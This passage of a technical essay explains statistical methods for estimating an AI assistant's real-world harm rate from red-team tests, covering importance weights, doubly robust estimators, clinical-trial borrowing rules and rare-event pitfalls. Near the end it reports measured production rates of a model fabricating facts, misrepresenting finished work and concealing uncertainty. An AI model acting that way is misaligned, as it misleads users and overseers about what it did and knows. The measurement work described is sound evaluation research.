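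A plain average with a cap of 1 does very well in the table, but only because ordinary inputs are nearly harmless. Its *root mean squared error*, which combines bias and chance error into one typical size of error, is about 10 per 100,000, compared with 30 for the unchanged weights. A low cap in effect assumes that the inputs the red team neglected are safe. If ordinary inputs had a 0.1% chance of harm instead of 0.01%, the true rate would be about 130 per 100,000, while the capped estimate would average 44.5. The evaluator might easily miss the higher risk, because 37% of red-team sets would still contain no harmful response to an ordinary input.

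The best amount of shrinkage depends on the unknown answer, so some recent work avoids committing to one amount. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* fits a linear regression with the importance weights raised to each of several powers from 0 to 1, then averages the fits. It chooses the mixture by penalising both variance and distance from the fully weighted fit. A test on US birth records used 50 to 200 births from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. At every sample size, the averaged fit had the smallest prediction error and full weighting did worse than no weighting. Capping the importance weights at their 90th percentile barely improved on full weighting.

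That result is a reason for caution with small samples, but it doesn't justify skipping the weights. Even without weights, a regression line fitted to 2016 births is a fair guide to 2024 births, whereas the unweighted harm rate in the worked example is 97 times too high. The criterion for choosing the mixture would also be hard to use, because it measures bias against the fully weighted estimate, which has a standard error of 30 per 100,000 for the chat assistant.

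### When the weights have no upper limit

No weight exceeds 9.5 in the worked example, but density ratios can be unbounded even when the source covers every target input. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) study almost the same problem the evaluator faces, which is estimating the average of an unknown, bounded function over the target from labelled source data. One of their algorithms discards every source example whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold B. It needs a number of labelled examples proportional to B²/ε² to get within ε of the true average.

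The guarantee requires that at most a share ε of target inputs have ratios above B/4. For a harm rate of 44 per 100,000, a useful ε is perhaps 22 per 100,000, so the evaluator could discard almost none of the target's traffic. With B = 38, which is just large enough to keep the ordinary inputs, B²/ε² is about 30 billion. In the example, roughly 19,000 source tests would reduce the standard error to 22 per 100,000. The bound is much larger because it has to hold for every bounded function, including ones much more variable than a rare harm.

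Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, estimate a better-behaved quantity and then convert it. They compare the target with a mixture of source and target. If the target makes up a share α of the mixture, the *relative density ratio* is

φ = w / (αw + 1 − α)

which can never exceed 1/α. They estimate φ, truncate it at a limit that loosens as the data grow, and turn it back into w. With α = 0.5, an ordinary input has a φ of 1.81, close to the maximum of 2. The conversion restores the usual sensitivity, however. An estimate of 1.85 instead of 1.81 would give a weight of 12.3 instead of 9.5.

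Their results are theoretical and concern regression, which predicts the outcome for each input. To learn nearly as fast as it would with known ratios in all the cases they consider, the method needs far more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones. In the least smooth case, the size of the unlabelled set must grow as the square of the labelled set's size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation, truncation and conversion all leave some bias, which their method doesn't yet correct.

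A specialised product's inputs might lie on a lower-dimensional slice of the space that a general chat log fills, in which case the density ratio does not exist. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, show that source data can still help to estimate the outcome at a given target input, but the number of target tests they are equivalent to grows only as a fractional power of the number of source tests. If the source inputs fill ten dimensions, the target inputs fill two, and the risk varies moderately smoothly, the power is one third. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 source tests then count as about 22 target tests. An average over the whole deployment is easier to estimate than the risk of one input, so this figure is only a rough warning about very narrow deployments.

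### Adding the target's own tests

The 2,000 labelled target tests have a standard error of 47 per 100,000. They are less precise than the source tests, but they don't depend on the weights or on the assumption that risk is the same in both settings. The simplest way to use both is a weighted average of the two estimates:

θ̂ = λ θ̂_T + (1 − λ) θ̂_S

Let b be the bias of the source estimate. If the two estimates are independent, the mean squared error is

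λ²σ_T² + (1 − λ)²(σ_S² + b²)

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight on the target estimate:

λ = (σ_S² + b²) / (σ_T² + σ_S² + b²)

If the source estimate is unbiased, λ is 0.30 and the combined standard error is 26 per 100,000, the same as about 6,750 target tests would give. If the source estimate is double the true rate, or 44 per 100,000 too high, λ rises to 0.57 and the root mean squared error to 35 per 100,000, which is still lower than the 47 from the target tests alone.

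Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, study companies that want to use old product experiments to sharpen the result of a new one. They prove that when the bias and variances are known, borrowing from even one badly biased experiment reduces the mean squared error, by σ_T⁴/(σ_T² + σ_S² + b²). The gain shrinks as the bias grows but never reaches zero. Borrowing from several old experiments can reduce the error further, because positive and negative biases may cancel. This might happen with two chat logs, one with too many harmful requests and one with too few. But Zhang and colleagues find that when the biases have to be estimated, the cancellation is imperfect and the weights can overfit.

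All these figures assume that the importance weights are known. Sampling error in the 50,000 unlabelled target inputs adds only about 1.5 per 100,000 with a perfect classifier, but errors in the classifier can add much more. The slightly miscalibrated classifier described earlier gives the self-normalised estimate a bias of 15 per 100,000, which more source tests would not remove. Guarantees for estimated weights are also weak. When the weights come from logistic regression, Adil and Błasiok's bound on the number of examples grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256.

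If the risks really are the same, the evaluator could get a more precise estimate than a single λ gives by pooling all 12,000 labelled tests and weighting the pool to match the target. The target tests would contribute about 1,900 ordinary inputs, nearly twice as many as the source, but only about 98 borderline requests and two jailbreak attempts. The largest weight would fall from 9.5 to 3.9, and the standard error would fall to about 18. But the evaluator could no longer use λ to reduce the source's influence, which is the main protection against bias.

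### A bias too small to see

The formula for λ requires b, and the natural estimate of b is the difference between the two estimates. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that b is at least as hard to estimate as the harm rate. For independent estimates, the variance of the difference is σ_T² + σ_S², larger than σ_T². In the worked example, the difference has a standard error of 56 per 100,000, so a bias of 44 per 100,000 could not be distinguished from noise.

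The 2,000 target tests would contain 0.88 harms on average at the true rate, and 1.76 at the biased source estimate of 88 per 100,000. A clean run, with no harms, has a 41% chance at the true rate and a 17% chance at the biased one, so it is only weak evidence against the source estimate. Since 2,000 clean tests rule out only rates above 150 per 100,000, the source estimate could be more than three times the true rate and still be consistent with a clean run.

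More target tests would help detect the bias only up to a point. If the source estimate had no sampling error, detecting a bias of 44 with 80% probability would take about 23,000 target tests. But the source estimate has a standard error of 30, so even with unlimited target tests, the bias would be only about one and a half standard errors. With that many target tests, the evaluator would no longer need the source.

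Some undetectable biases do no harm. An evaluator who ignores the bias and uses λ = 0.30 still does better than with the target tests alone if b² is below σ_T² + σ_S², which means a bias below 56 per 100,000. With a bias of 44, the root mean squared error is 40, compared with 47 from the target tests alone and a best possible 35. Moderately large biases are the dangerous ones, because they can push the error above 47 without being detected. With a bias of 100, the error is 75, and a clean run still wouldn't contradict the source.

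Oberst and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated five ways of combining a biased and an unbiased estimate. None can beat the unbiased estimate at every level of bias. In one typical setting, the method that tolerated the most bias stopped improving on the unbiased estimate once the bias reached about two of that estimate's standard errors. Most methods did worst at three to five standard errors, where the bias was large enough to matter but still hard to detect. The simulations used normally distributed estimates, a more favorable case than a harm count that is usually zero or one.

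### Borrowing rules from clinical trials

Medical statisticians have faced this problem for longer. In trials for rare diseases, investigators sometimes supplement a small randomised control group with *external controls*, who are patients from earlier trials or health records. The randomised controls correspond to the target tests, and the external controls correspond to the source data.

*Test-then-pool* is the simplest rule. Investigators test whether the two control groups have different outcomes, pool them if the test finds no significant difference, and otherwise discard the external group. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of these methods, lists several problems. A small trial may lack the power to detect bias, so investigators pool the groups when they shouldn't. When the test does find a difference, they discard all the external data, even if the bias is modest. The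 later analysis also has to account for the role of chance in the decision to pool.

For the chat assistant, the rule would almost never detect an upward bias of 44, because even zero harms in the target tests would not be significant. If the source estimate were somewhat above 150 per 100,000, zero harms would reject it at the 5% level. But the evaluator would then rely on the target tests alone, which give an estimate of zero. The rule does little better when the source estimate is too low, which is the more worrying mistake for safety. If the source put the rate at 44 and the true rate were 88, rejecting the source would take at least four harms in the target tests, which would happen only about 10% of the time.

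Requiring evidence that the bias is small before pooling doesn't solve the problem. The review mentions equivalence tests, which impose this requirement, and Zhang and colleagues propose a similar rule for their product experiments. With a standard error of 56, the evaluator could never show that the bias is below 44, and so would never borrow tests under this rule.

#### Letting the data set the amount

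Adaptive methods borrow more when the two groups have similar results and less when they don't. The most direct version puts the observed difference and the estimated variances into the formula for λ. Oberst and colleagues use it as their reference method, and it tolerated more bias than the alternatives in all their simulations. But it fails when harms are rare. If the 2,000 target tests find no harm, which would happen 41% of the time, their estimated variance is zero, so the formula gives them all the weight and the combined estimate is zero. The estimated variance of the source can be just as misleading. If the source contains no harm from an ordinary input, its apparent standard error of 5 would leave the target tests with about 1% of the weight before any allowance for bias.

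The evaluator could avoid this by calculating both variances from an assumed harm rate of 44 per 100,000, but the method would still treat chance variation as bias. Even if the source estimate were exactly right, a target run with no harms would pull the combined estimate down to 19, and one with two harms would push it up to 80. With λ fixed at 0.30, the combined estimates would be 31 and 61.

A Bayesian alternative, the *robust meta-analytic-predictive prior*, mixes a prior based on the external data with a vague one that is meant to get most of the weight if the two groups conflict. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (Chiam, König and Posch, 2026) uses a vague prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This works badly for rare harms, though it may be sensible for a treatment that helps a fifth of patients. Suppose the evaluator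 gives the two priors equal weight, and the one based on the source is tightly centred on the biased estimate of 88 per 100,000. A clean target run has a 17% chance under that prior but only a 0.05% chance under the vague one, which puts most of its probability on much higher rates. A clean run would therefore raise the weight on the biased prior from 50% to 99.7%.

One finer-grained method, *selective borrowing*, keeps only the external patients whose outcomes seem compatible with the trial. Another models the bias as a function of patients' characteristics and subtracts it. According to *Externally Controlled Trials*, selective borrowing works poorly when the randomised control group is small, and a flexible model of the bias can use up most of the information that the external data were meant to add. *A Non-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Bounding Bias in Hybrid Control Trials* (2025)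 notes that selective methods also gain less power than full pooling because they are cautious about which patients to include. The evaluator expects less than one harm in the target tests, and so has almost no evidence for judging individual source tests.

Adaptive rules also can't undo a biased choice of source. Chiam and colleagues give the example of three past trials with control response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Dropping the trial with the highest rate makes the other two look more consistent, but it lowers the average control rate to 17.5% and so makes a new treatment look better. Such a choice can often be justified, for example by the age of the data. An evaluator who has several red-team sets and knows their harm rates could make the same mistake. Draft guidance from Britain's medicines regulator requires trial sponsors to specify and lock their external data in advance, and evaluators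 could adopt the same rule.

#### Whether borrowing can support an all-clear

Some critics consider adaptive borrowing illusory, because a control group small enough to need help is also too small to reveal bias. The review accepts that these methods can miss some discrepancies in a small sample, but argues that they catch large ones. It recommends comparing them with the realistic alternatives, which are a weak trial without borrowing or full pooling without safeguards. This defence is fair when the evaluator wants a best estimate, but less convincing when the aim is to certify that the harm rate is below some limit.

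The medical equivalent of a false certificate is a *type I error*, declaring that a treatment works when it doesn't. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (2025) states that strict control of this error generally prevents any gain in power from external data. *Externally Controlled Trials* disagrees in part, because the proof assumes that a single most powerful test exists, and many trials are more complicated. But such a test does exist for checking whether one harm rate is below a limit using independent yes/no labels. An evaluator who insists on at most a 5% chance of a false certificate, however biased the source, therefore probably can't gain anything by borrowing.

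The alternative is to state a limit on the bias and accept that the conclusion depends on it. If the evaluator can argue that the source estimate is off by at most 44 per 100,000, fixing λ at 0.57 keeps the root mean squared error at or below 35. If there is no bias, the error is 30 instead of 26. The combined estimate has a lower error than the target tests alone until the bias reaches about 84 per 100,000. The evaluator has to justify the limit from what they know about the two settings, such as whether they use the same model version, system prompt and judge, because the 2,000 target tests can't justify it.

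## Adding a prediction of the outcome

So far, the evaluator has used the 50,000 unlabelled target inputs only to calculate the weights, but they can also be used to predict harm. A second model, trained on the labelled source tests, estimates the chance μ(x) that an input leads to a harmful response, and the evaluator averages its predictions over the target inputs. Errors in the predictions can bias this average, just as errors in the weights can bias the weighted average. A *doubly robust estimator* combines the two averages and stays valid if either the weights or the predictions are accurate enough.

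### How the two models combine

Write m(x) for the predicted risk of an input and ŵ(x) for its estimated weight. The calculation has three steps:

1. Predict the risk of every unlabelled target input and average the predictions.
2. For each source test, subtract the predicted risk from the harm label. The difference is the *residual*.
3. Multiply each residual by the test's weight, average over the source tests, and add the result to the first average.

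θ̂ = (1/n_T) Σ m(x_j) + (1/n_S) Σ ŵ(x_i) [Y_i − m(x_i)]

Suppose the model for the chat assistant predicts the right risks for borderline requests and jailbreak attempts, but predicts 0.015% instead of 0.01% for ordinary inputs. The first step then gives 48.8 harms per 100,000 instead of 44. Among the 1,000 ordinary source tests, the model predicts 0.15 harms instead of the expected 0.1, so the residuals add up to −0.05 on average. Multiplying by the weight of 9.5 and dividing by 10,000 gives −4.75 per 100,000, which brings the estimate back to 44.

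With wrong weights, the correction is incomplete. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, give an exact formula for the average error that remains when both models are fixed in advance. For a harm rate, it is

E[θ̂] − θ = E_S[(w − ŵ)(m − μ)]

The first step is wrong by E_T[m − μ], which equals E_S[w(m − μ)] because weighting turns a source average into a target average. The correction removes E_S[ŵ(m − μ)]. The remaining error, E_S[(w − ŵ)(m − μ)], is the average product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is right for every input.

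The table shows the expected estimates per 100,000 for several predicted risks. The last column uses the weight of about 6.5 that the slightly miscalibrated classifier gave ordinary inputs. The other weights and predictions are correct.

| Predicted risk of an ordinary input | Prediction alone | Doubly robust, exact weights | Doubly robust, ordinary weight 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.5 | 44 | 41.0 |
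| 0.01% (correct) | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.015% | 48.8 | 44 | 45.5 |
| 0.03% | 63 | 44 | 50.1 |

In the third row, the weight is 32% too low, so 32% of the prediction's error of 4.75 remains. The first row gives the same 41 as weighting without a prediction, because a predicted risk of zero leaves the ordinary labels unchanged. A bad prediction can therefore make the estimate worse than no prediction would, as in the last row. This matters for rare harms, because zero is within 0.01 percentage points of the true risk of an ordinary input, and few models could reliably get closer.

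The product also explains why statisticians are willing to use flexible machine learning here. The theory in Guerdan and colleagues requires the product of the two models' typical errors to shrink faster than 1/√n, the rate at which sampling error shrinks. The product does so if each error shrinks a little faster than 1/n^(1/4). At a rate of exactly 1/n^(1/4), 16 times as much data halves each model's error, so the product falls to a quarter, as does the sampling error. With only weighting or only prediction, a single model would have to reach the faster rate, which flexible methods usually don't.

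Double robustness does not protect against violations of the two assumptions behind reweighting. If the same input carries a different risk in the target than in the source, both models learn the source's risk. If the source does not overlap with part of the target, it has no tests there, and so no residuals to correct the predictions.

### Why both models need held-out tests

The error formula no longer holds if the evaluator trains the models on the same tests that supply the residuals, because a flexible model can memorise labels. Suppose one of the 1,000 ordinary tests drew a harmful response. A model that has memorised this result predicts a risk of 1 for that input, so the residual is zero and the correction loses 95 per 100,000. The model may still predict almost no risk for similar inputs in the target, in which case the estimate leaves out that harm.

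*Cross-fitting* prevents this by training the harm predictor in the same rotation as the domain classifier. The evaluator trains both models without one fold of source tests, calculates the residuals on that fold, and repeats this for each fold. Guerdan and colleagues use five folds and split only the source data, while Shi and colleagues also split the unlabelled target data.

### Prediction-powered inference

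*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the same two parts but no weights. It suits evaluators who have a few human labels and many automatic ones. They average the automatic labels over the unlabelled data, then add the average residual from the human-labelled data.

Standard PPI assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution. The 2,000 labelled target tests meet this condition, so an evaluator could use PPI with them without a domain classifier. The red-team tests come from a different distribution. If the model predicts an 8% risk for jailbreak attempts when the true risk is 10%, the 4,000 attempts in the source contain 80 more harms than predicted. Without weights, these harms add 800 per 100,000 to the estimate when the right correction is 2, so the estimate is 842 instead of 44.

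Two refinements, PPI++ and RePPI, don't solve this problem because both still rely on the labelled data being representative. PPI++ adjusts how much weight the predictions get, and RePPI first recalibrates them against the human labels.

### Experiments with rated conversations

Guerdan and colleagues compared these methods on two collections of real conversations with chatbots. They tried to estimate the average rating that a target group of people would give to a target set of conversations, using ratings from other people on other conversations. Some raters dropped out, so they weighted each completed rating by the density ratio divided by the probability that the rater would complete it.

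One experiment used 1,000 conversations from PRISM. Researchers had asked users in the source conversations to raise controversial topics, while users in the target conversations had no such guidance. The outcome was helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 100, rated by GPT-5 in place of human raters. The other experiment used 300 conversations from DICES, each with 25 safety ratings from real people on a scale from 1 to 4. The source conversations each had one type of harm, such as misinformation, and the target conversations had several. In both experiments, the source raters had the demographic mix of the DICES raters, and the target raters had that of the US population.

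Guerdan and colleagues represented each exchange by embedding the user's message and the response together and reducing the embedding to 15 dimensions. They also gave the outcome model a simulated rating, meant to represent the rating a language model would give when playing a person with the rater's characteristics. In the main experiments, they made these ratings by adding a controlled amount of error to the true ones. They varied the shift, the dropout rate and the quality of the simulated ratings, and ran 40 trials per setting.

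The table gives averages over all settings. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true average rating.

| Method | PRISM error | PRISM coverage | DICES error | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Simulated ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Prediction alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
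| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, separate models for the weights | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone was far worse on PRISM than using no weights, probably in part because Guerdan and colleagues used the plain average. Any error in the overall scale of the weights carries over to that average. If the true average rating were 70, weights averaging 0.64 instead of 1 would produce an error of about 25 points. A self-normalised average would have avoided this error. The doubly robust estimator is much less sensitive to it, because it multiplies the weights by residuals instead of whole ratings. If the residuals averaged one point, the same mistake would shift the estimate by about a third of a point.

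#### Learning the weights directly

The best results came from a different way of fitting the weights. Ideally, the evaluator would choose a function β(x) that minimises its average squared distance from the true weights, E_S[(β − w)²]. The true weights are unknown, but the expression expands to

E_S[β²] − 2E_S[wβ] + E_S[w²]

The middle term equals −2E_T[β], again because weighting turns a source average into a target average, and the last term doesn't depend on β. The evaluator can therefore minimise the *Riesz loss*,

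E_S[β²] − 2E_T[β]

which requires only samples from the two sets. For ordinary inputs in the worked example, this is 0.1β² − 1.9β, which is smallest at β = 9.5, the correct weight. When some raters drop out, the first term counts only completed ratings.

The usual alternative is to fit one model for the density ratio and another for dropout, then divide. Guerdan and colleagues point out that errors multiply in the division, and that a classifier can separate two groups well but still give poor probabilities. The Riesz loss penalises errors in the final weights themselves. On DICES, it raised coverage from 32% to 86%. The gain might be smaller if the judge has labelled every source test, because there is then no dropout to model. The same criterion, under the name uLSIF, failed to give usable weights on some of the small data sets that Loog tested.

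#### How far the results carry over

These experiments were easier than a real transfer from red-team tests. Guerdan and colleagues controlled the size of the shift by mixing target conversations into the source, which guaranteed some overlap except in the most extreme settings. They also chose a simpler network partly because it improved coverage, but an evaluator who doesn't know the true answer can't tune for coverage.

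With simulated ratings, coverage reached the intended level on both collections only when their correlation with the true ratings was at least about 0.65. Ratings from actual language models on DICES had lower correlations, such as 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. Even so, several of these models gave coverage comparable to that of simulated ratings with a correlation of 0.6, and the doubly robust estimator had clearly better coverage than RePPI with every model.

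### Chatbot preferences and hospital records

Two studies from 2026 used shifts that arose naturally. Shi and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote on which is better. They wanted to know how well a model trained on the votes of six AI judges would predict the choices of later users. They had three groups of comparisons from April to June 2023, with no user in more than one group:

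- 2,816 early comparisons with the users' choices;
- 3,590 from the following weeks with only the AI judges' votes;
- 1,499 later ones, the target, with neither.

The measure was the *AUC*, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One correction used weighted residuals from the early users' choices, and a second used weighted residuals from the AI judges' votes to allow for error in the trained model.

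The estimate was 0.848, with a 95% interval from 0.814 to 0.881. When Shi and colleagues then revealed the later users' choices, the AUC was 0.810 or 0.812, depending on how they fitted the model, which is just below the interval. Two simpler estimates were closer, at about 0.80 without any corrections and about 0.825 with only the correction from users' choices.

Shi and colleagues caution that these are different quantities. The estimate concerns the ideal model that unlimited votes from the AI judges would produce, which could well predict better than the models they fitted. They take the result to support only the narrower conclusion that the AUC stayed above 0.80. That is reasonable, but it makes the study a weak test of the estimator's accuracy. The shift was also large for groups collected only weeks apart. The 2,816 early comparisons had an effective sample size of 428, and the largest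 weight was 55.

The corrections did better in a second application, which used Californian census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Shi and colleagues created the shift by sampling people of different ages for each group. The uncorrected estimate of the AUC was 0.707 and the fully corrected estimate was 0.866, compared with a revealed value of 0.855. Only 447 people in the source had true income labels. But in simulations with boosted decision trees, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 29% to 92% of the time, depending on the quantity being estimated. So double robustness doesn't make every machine-learning model safe.

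*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) studies how to predict a medical model's error in a new hospital, using eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. Some outcomes are known only for patients whose doctors ordered the relevant test, so the estimator has to correct for who was tested as well as for differences between hospitals. An AI evaluator would face the same problem if human judges had read only the responses that looked suspicious.

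Ulichney and Coston trained a model on 1,095 patients from one hospital and used another 730 patients from the same hospital as source data. The targets were three hospitals whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The patients' characteristics were real, but the researchers simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error. They also simulated which source patients had labels, keeping the labeled share at about 30% while varying how strongly a patient's chance of having a label depended on age. They ran each setting 20 times.

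The doubly robust estimator had the least bias in all three hospitals, while weighting alone was clearly biased. Its advantage in total error was smaller. In one hospital, a method that ignored who had been tested did about as well as the doubly robust estimator, and in another, so did a method that ignored the difference between hospitals. In the third, the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods. Ulichney and Coston also applied the estimators to four real laboratory outcomes, including signs of heart damage. Nobody knows the true error for those outcomes, so the results show only that the methods can disagree.

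Their simulations of violated assumptions are more directly relevant to safety tests. When patients with the same characteristics had different risks in the source and target populations, every estimator became more biased as the difference grew, and the doubly robust estimator did about as well as weighting alone. When some target patients came from a region with few source patients, the doubly robust estimator had the lowest bias and error.

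### Why the gain is small for a rare harm

None of these studies estimated the rate of a rare event. PRISM and DICES contain ratings, and the outcome in the Chatbot Arena study was which of two answers a user preferred. In the hospital simulation, about half of the younger patients had the outcome, and in most older groups, more than 90% did. For such outcomes, a prediction can remove much of the random variation. If predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings, subtracting them reduces the variance by up to 36%.

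A predicted risk can't do this for the chat assistant. Even if the evaluator knew that each ordinary input had exactly a 0.01% chance of harm, they wouldn't know which one in 10,000 would draw the harmful response, so the source estimate's standard error would stay at about 30 per 100,000. Using perfect risk predictions with the 2,000 target tests, as in PPI, would lower the target estimate's standard error only from 47 to 46 per 100,000.

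The prediction has no effect in the simplest case, where the weights are exact and the model predicts the same risk for all ordinary inputs. If the red team saw no harm from ordinary inputs, as happens in about 90% of such sets, the correction subtracts what the prediction added for them. The estimate is then around 34.5 per 100,000, whatever risk the model predicted. One harmful response to an ordinary input would add 95 per 100,000. The correction therefore depends on the same few heavily weighted cases as weighting alone.

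Predictions are more useful if they can draw on the model's response. Guerdan and colleagues had responses for the target conversations and lacked only the ratings. If the evaluator could run the model on all 50,000 target inputs, an automatic grader could look for harmful responses. A grader that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 could reduce the standard error from 30 to about 25. But it would flag only about 23 of the 50,000 responses, and expert judges could read all of those. That would find most of the target's harmful responses, so the evaluator would need the red team's tests much less.

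The errors in these experiments are also large compared with the rate of a rare harm. An error of 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4 is 0.67% of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of the same proportion would be 670 per 100,000, about 15 times the assistant's true harm rate.

### The missing direct test

No study seems to have reweighted red-team results to match a deployment and then compared the estimate with the harm rate measured there. The evidence for the method comes from its mathematics and from experiments on other outcomes.

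OpenAI's deployment simulation is the closest substitute. Williams and colleagues compared predicted and actual production rates for 60 combinations of a misbehaviour category and a deployment. They sampled real conversations uniformly, though, so they needed no weights. Their conversions from the Challenging Prompts started from inputs that had caused failures. The simulation was more accurate than these conversions in all four categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5× between models, but in only two of the five whose rates changed less. But a conversion applies one factor to a whole category, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well weights for individual prompts would work.

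A company with these data could run the direct test fairly easily by training a domain classifier to distinguish the Challenging Prompts from production conversations, weighting the failures and comparing the results with the known rates. For GPT-5.4 and harassment, the weights would have to lower the failure rate by a factor of about 330. The test would be demanding because the prompts had already made earlier models fail. A prompt with that history is probably riskier than a production message with a similar embedding, and the weights would not correct for the difference.

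Outside researchers lack the data for a full test. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic, and few companies publish harm rates for their products. Researchers could still run a partial test by treating public chats as the deployment. For example, they could run an open-weight model on 100,000 WildChat conversations, judge every response, and check whether reweighted results from AdvBench or HarmBench give the same harm rate. At 44 harms per 100,000, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 15%, which is small enough to detect an estimate that was off by a factor of two. This would test the weights and the overlap between the benchmark and the chats, but not whether a live product responds as the test set-up does.

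## Why rare harms are the hardest case

The overlap condition asks for more than the plain weighted average needs. The harm rate adds up P_T(x)μ(x) over all inputs, and an input that never leads to harm contributes nothing, so the source data can omit it without causing an error. The condition that matters is

P_S(x) > 0 whenever P_T(x) μ(x) > 0

*Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) states this condition for engineering simulations, such as wind turbine models, in which the same settings can give a different result on each run. A language model can likewise give different answers to the same input.

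If ordinary inputs to the chat assistant never caused harm, the true rate would be 34.5 per 100,000, and the plain average would be right even if the red team sent no ordinary prompts. The self-normalised average would still be 690. This seems to favour red-team data, since red teams look for inputs that cause harm and skip the harmless traffic that would fill most of a random sample. In the extreme case where every input either always or never causes harm, Chen and Choe's formula implies that the best sample contains only harmful inputs and has no sampling error.

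To use this, the evaluator would have to know in advance which inputs can cause harm, which is a large part of what the tests are meant to find out. Few inputs have exactly zero risk, either. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to several open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. A single clean response is therefore weak evidence that an input is harmless.

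### Two opposite gaps

Public chats tend to lack dangerous inputs. Suppose a publisher removes toxic chats from a dataset, and the evaluator tests the model on 10,000 of the rest, of which 95% are ordinary inputs, 5% are borderline requests and none are jailbreak attempts. Even with exact weights, the estimate averages 34 per 100,000, because it misses the 10 from jailbreak attempts. Unfiltered chats can have gaps too, as WildChat does for agentic work. A larger sample helps, but even a very large one can miss a rare failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

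This gap is fairly easy to notice and fill. The 50,000 unlabelled target inputs contain about 50 jailbreak attempts, which stand out because nothing in the source resembles them. Red teams already write such prompts. But a harm rate counts each harmful response once, however serious it is. If one input in a million asks for help with a weapon and half of these requests succeed, they add only 0.05 per 100,000 to the rate, so an estimate could miss them all and still look very accurate.

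Red-team sets have the opposite gap, because they lack the ordinary inputs that cause harm through volume. An ordinary input to the chat assistant is a thousand times less likely to get a harmful response than a jailbreak attempt, but ordinary inputs are 950 times as common. With ten million inputs a day, the assistant would give about 950 harmful responses to ordinary inputs and 1,000 to jailbreak attempts.

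OpenAI's data show that a set of difficult prompts can miss both common and rare failures. In GPT-5.4's production traffic, the three most common kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked were fabricating facts (322.3 per 100,000 responses), misrepresenting finished work (259.1) and concealing uncertainty (246.8). People can run into all three without trying to break the model, and the Challenging Prompts cover none of them. The prompts do cover extremist content, but all four models in the study had a 0.0% failure rate on them, while GPT-5.4 produced such content in 4.6 of every 100,000 production responses. The set of prompts may have been too small, or the production failures may have come from quite different messages, but in either case reweighting the test results would still give a rate of zero.

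### The harm that most red-team sets miss

The red team in the worked example sent 1,000 ordinary prompts. But at a risk of 0.01% each, there is a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) that none of them gets a harmful response. Each prompt that does get one adds 95 per 100,000 to the plain average.

| Harmful responses to ordinary inputs | Share of red-team sets | Average estimate per 100,000 | Typical 95% interval |
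|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 34.5 | 25 to 44 |
| One | 9.0% | 129.5 | 0 to 316 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 224.5 or more | 0 to 488 or wider |

The estimates average 44 per 100,000 over many red-team sets, as they should, but no row is centred near 44. Nine in ten evaluators would probably report a rate that is too low, and the tenth would report a rate about three times too high.

Over all red-team sets, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true rate only about 55% of the time. Its width depends on the variation among the harms in the sample, so when none of them is heavily weighted, the 25 or so borderline ones make the estimate look precise. In that case the interval contains the true rate only about half the time. The bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same tests, has the same weakness because it can't draw a harm that the tests don't contain.

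Effective sample size doesn't depend on the labels, so it is 1,107 in every row of the table and can't serve as a warning either. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. It estimates how often a small model turns a harmless opening into a toxic story, which happens about once in 80,000 attempts. One version of the method, a control that grouped partial stories at random, had by far the largest effective sample size in the comparison (4,085), but its "zero rate", apparently the share of runs that found no toxic story, was 91.2%.

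#### The same trap in engineering

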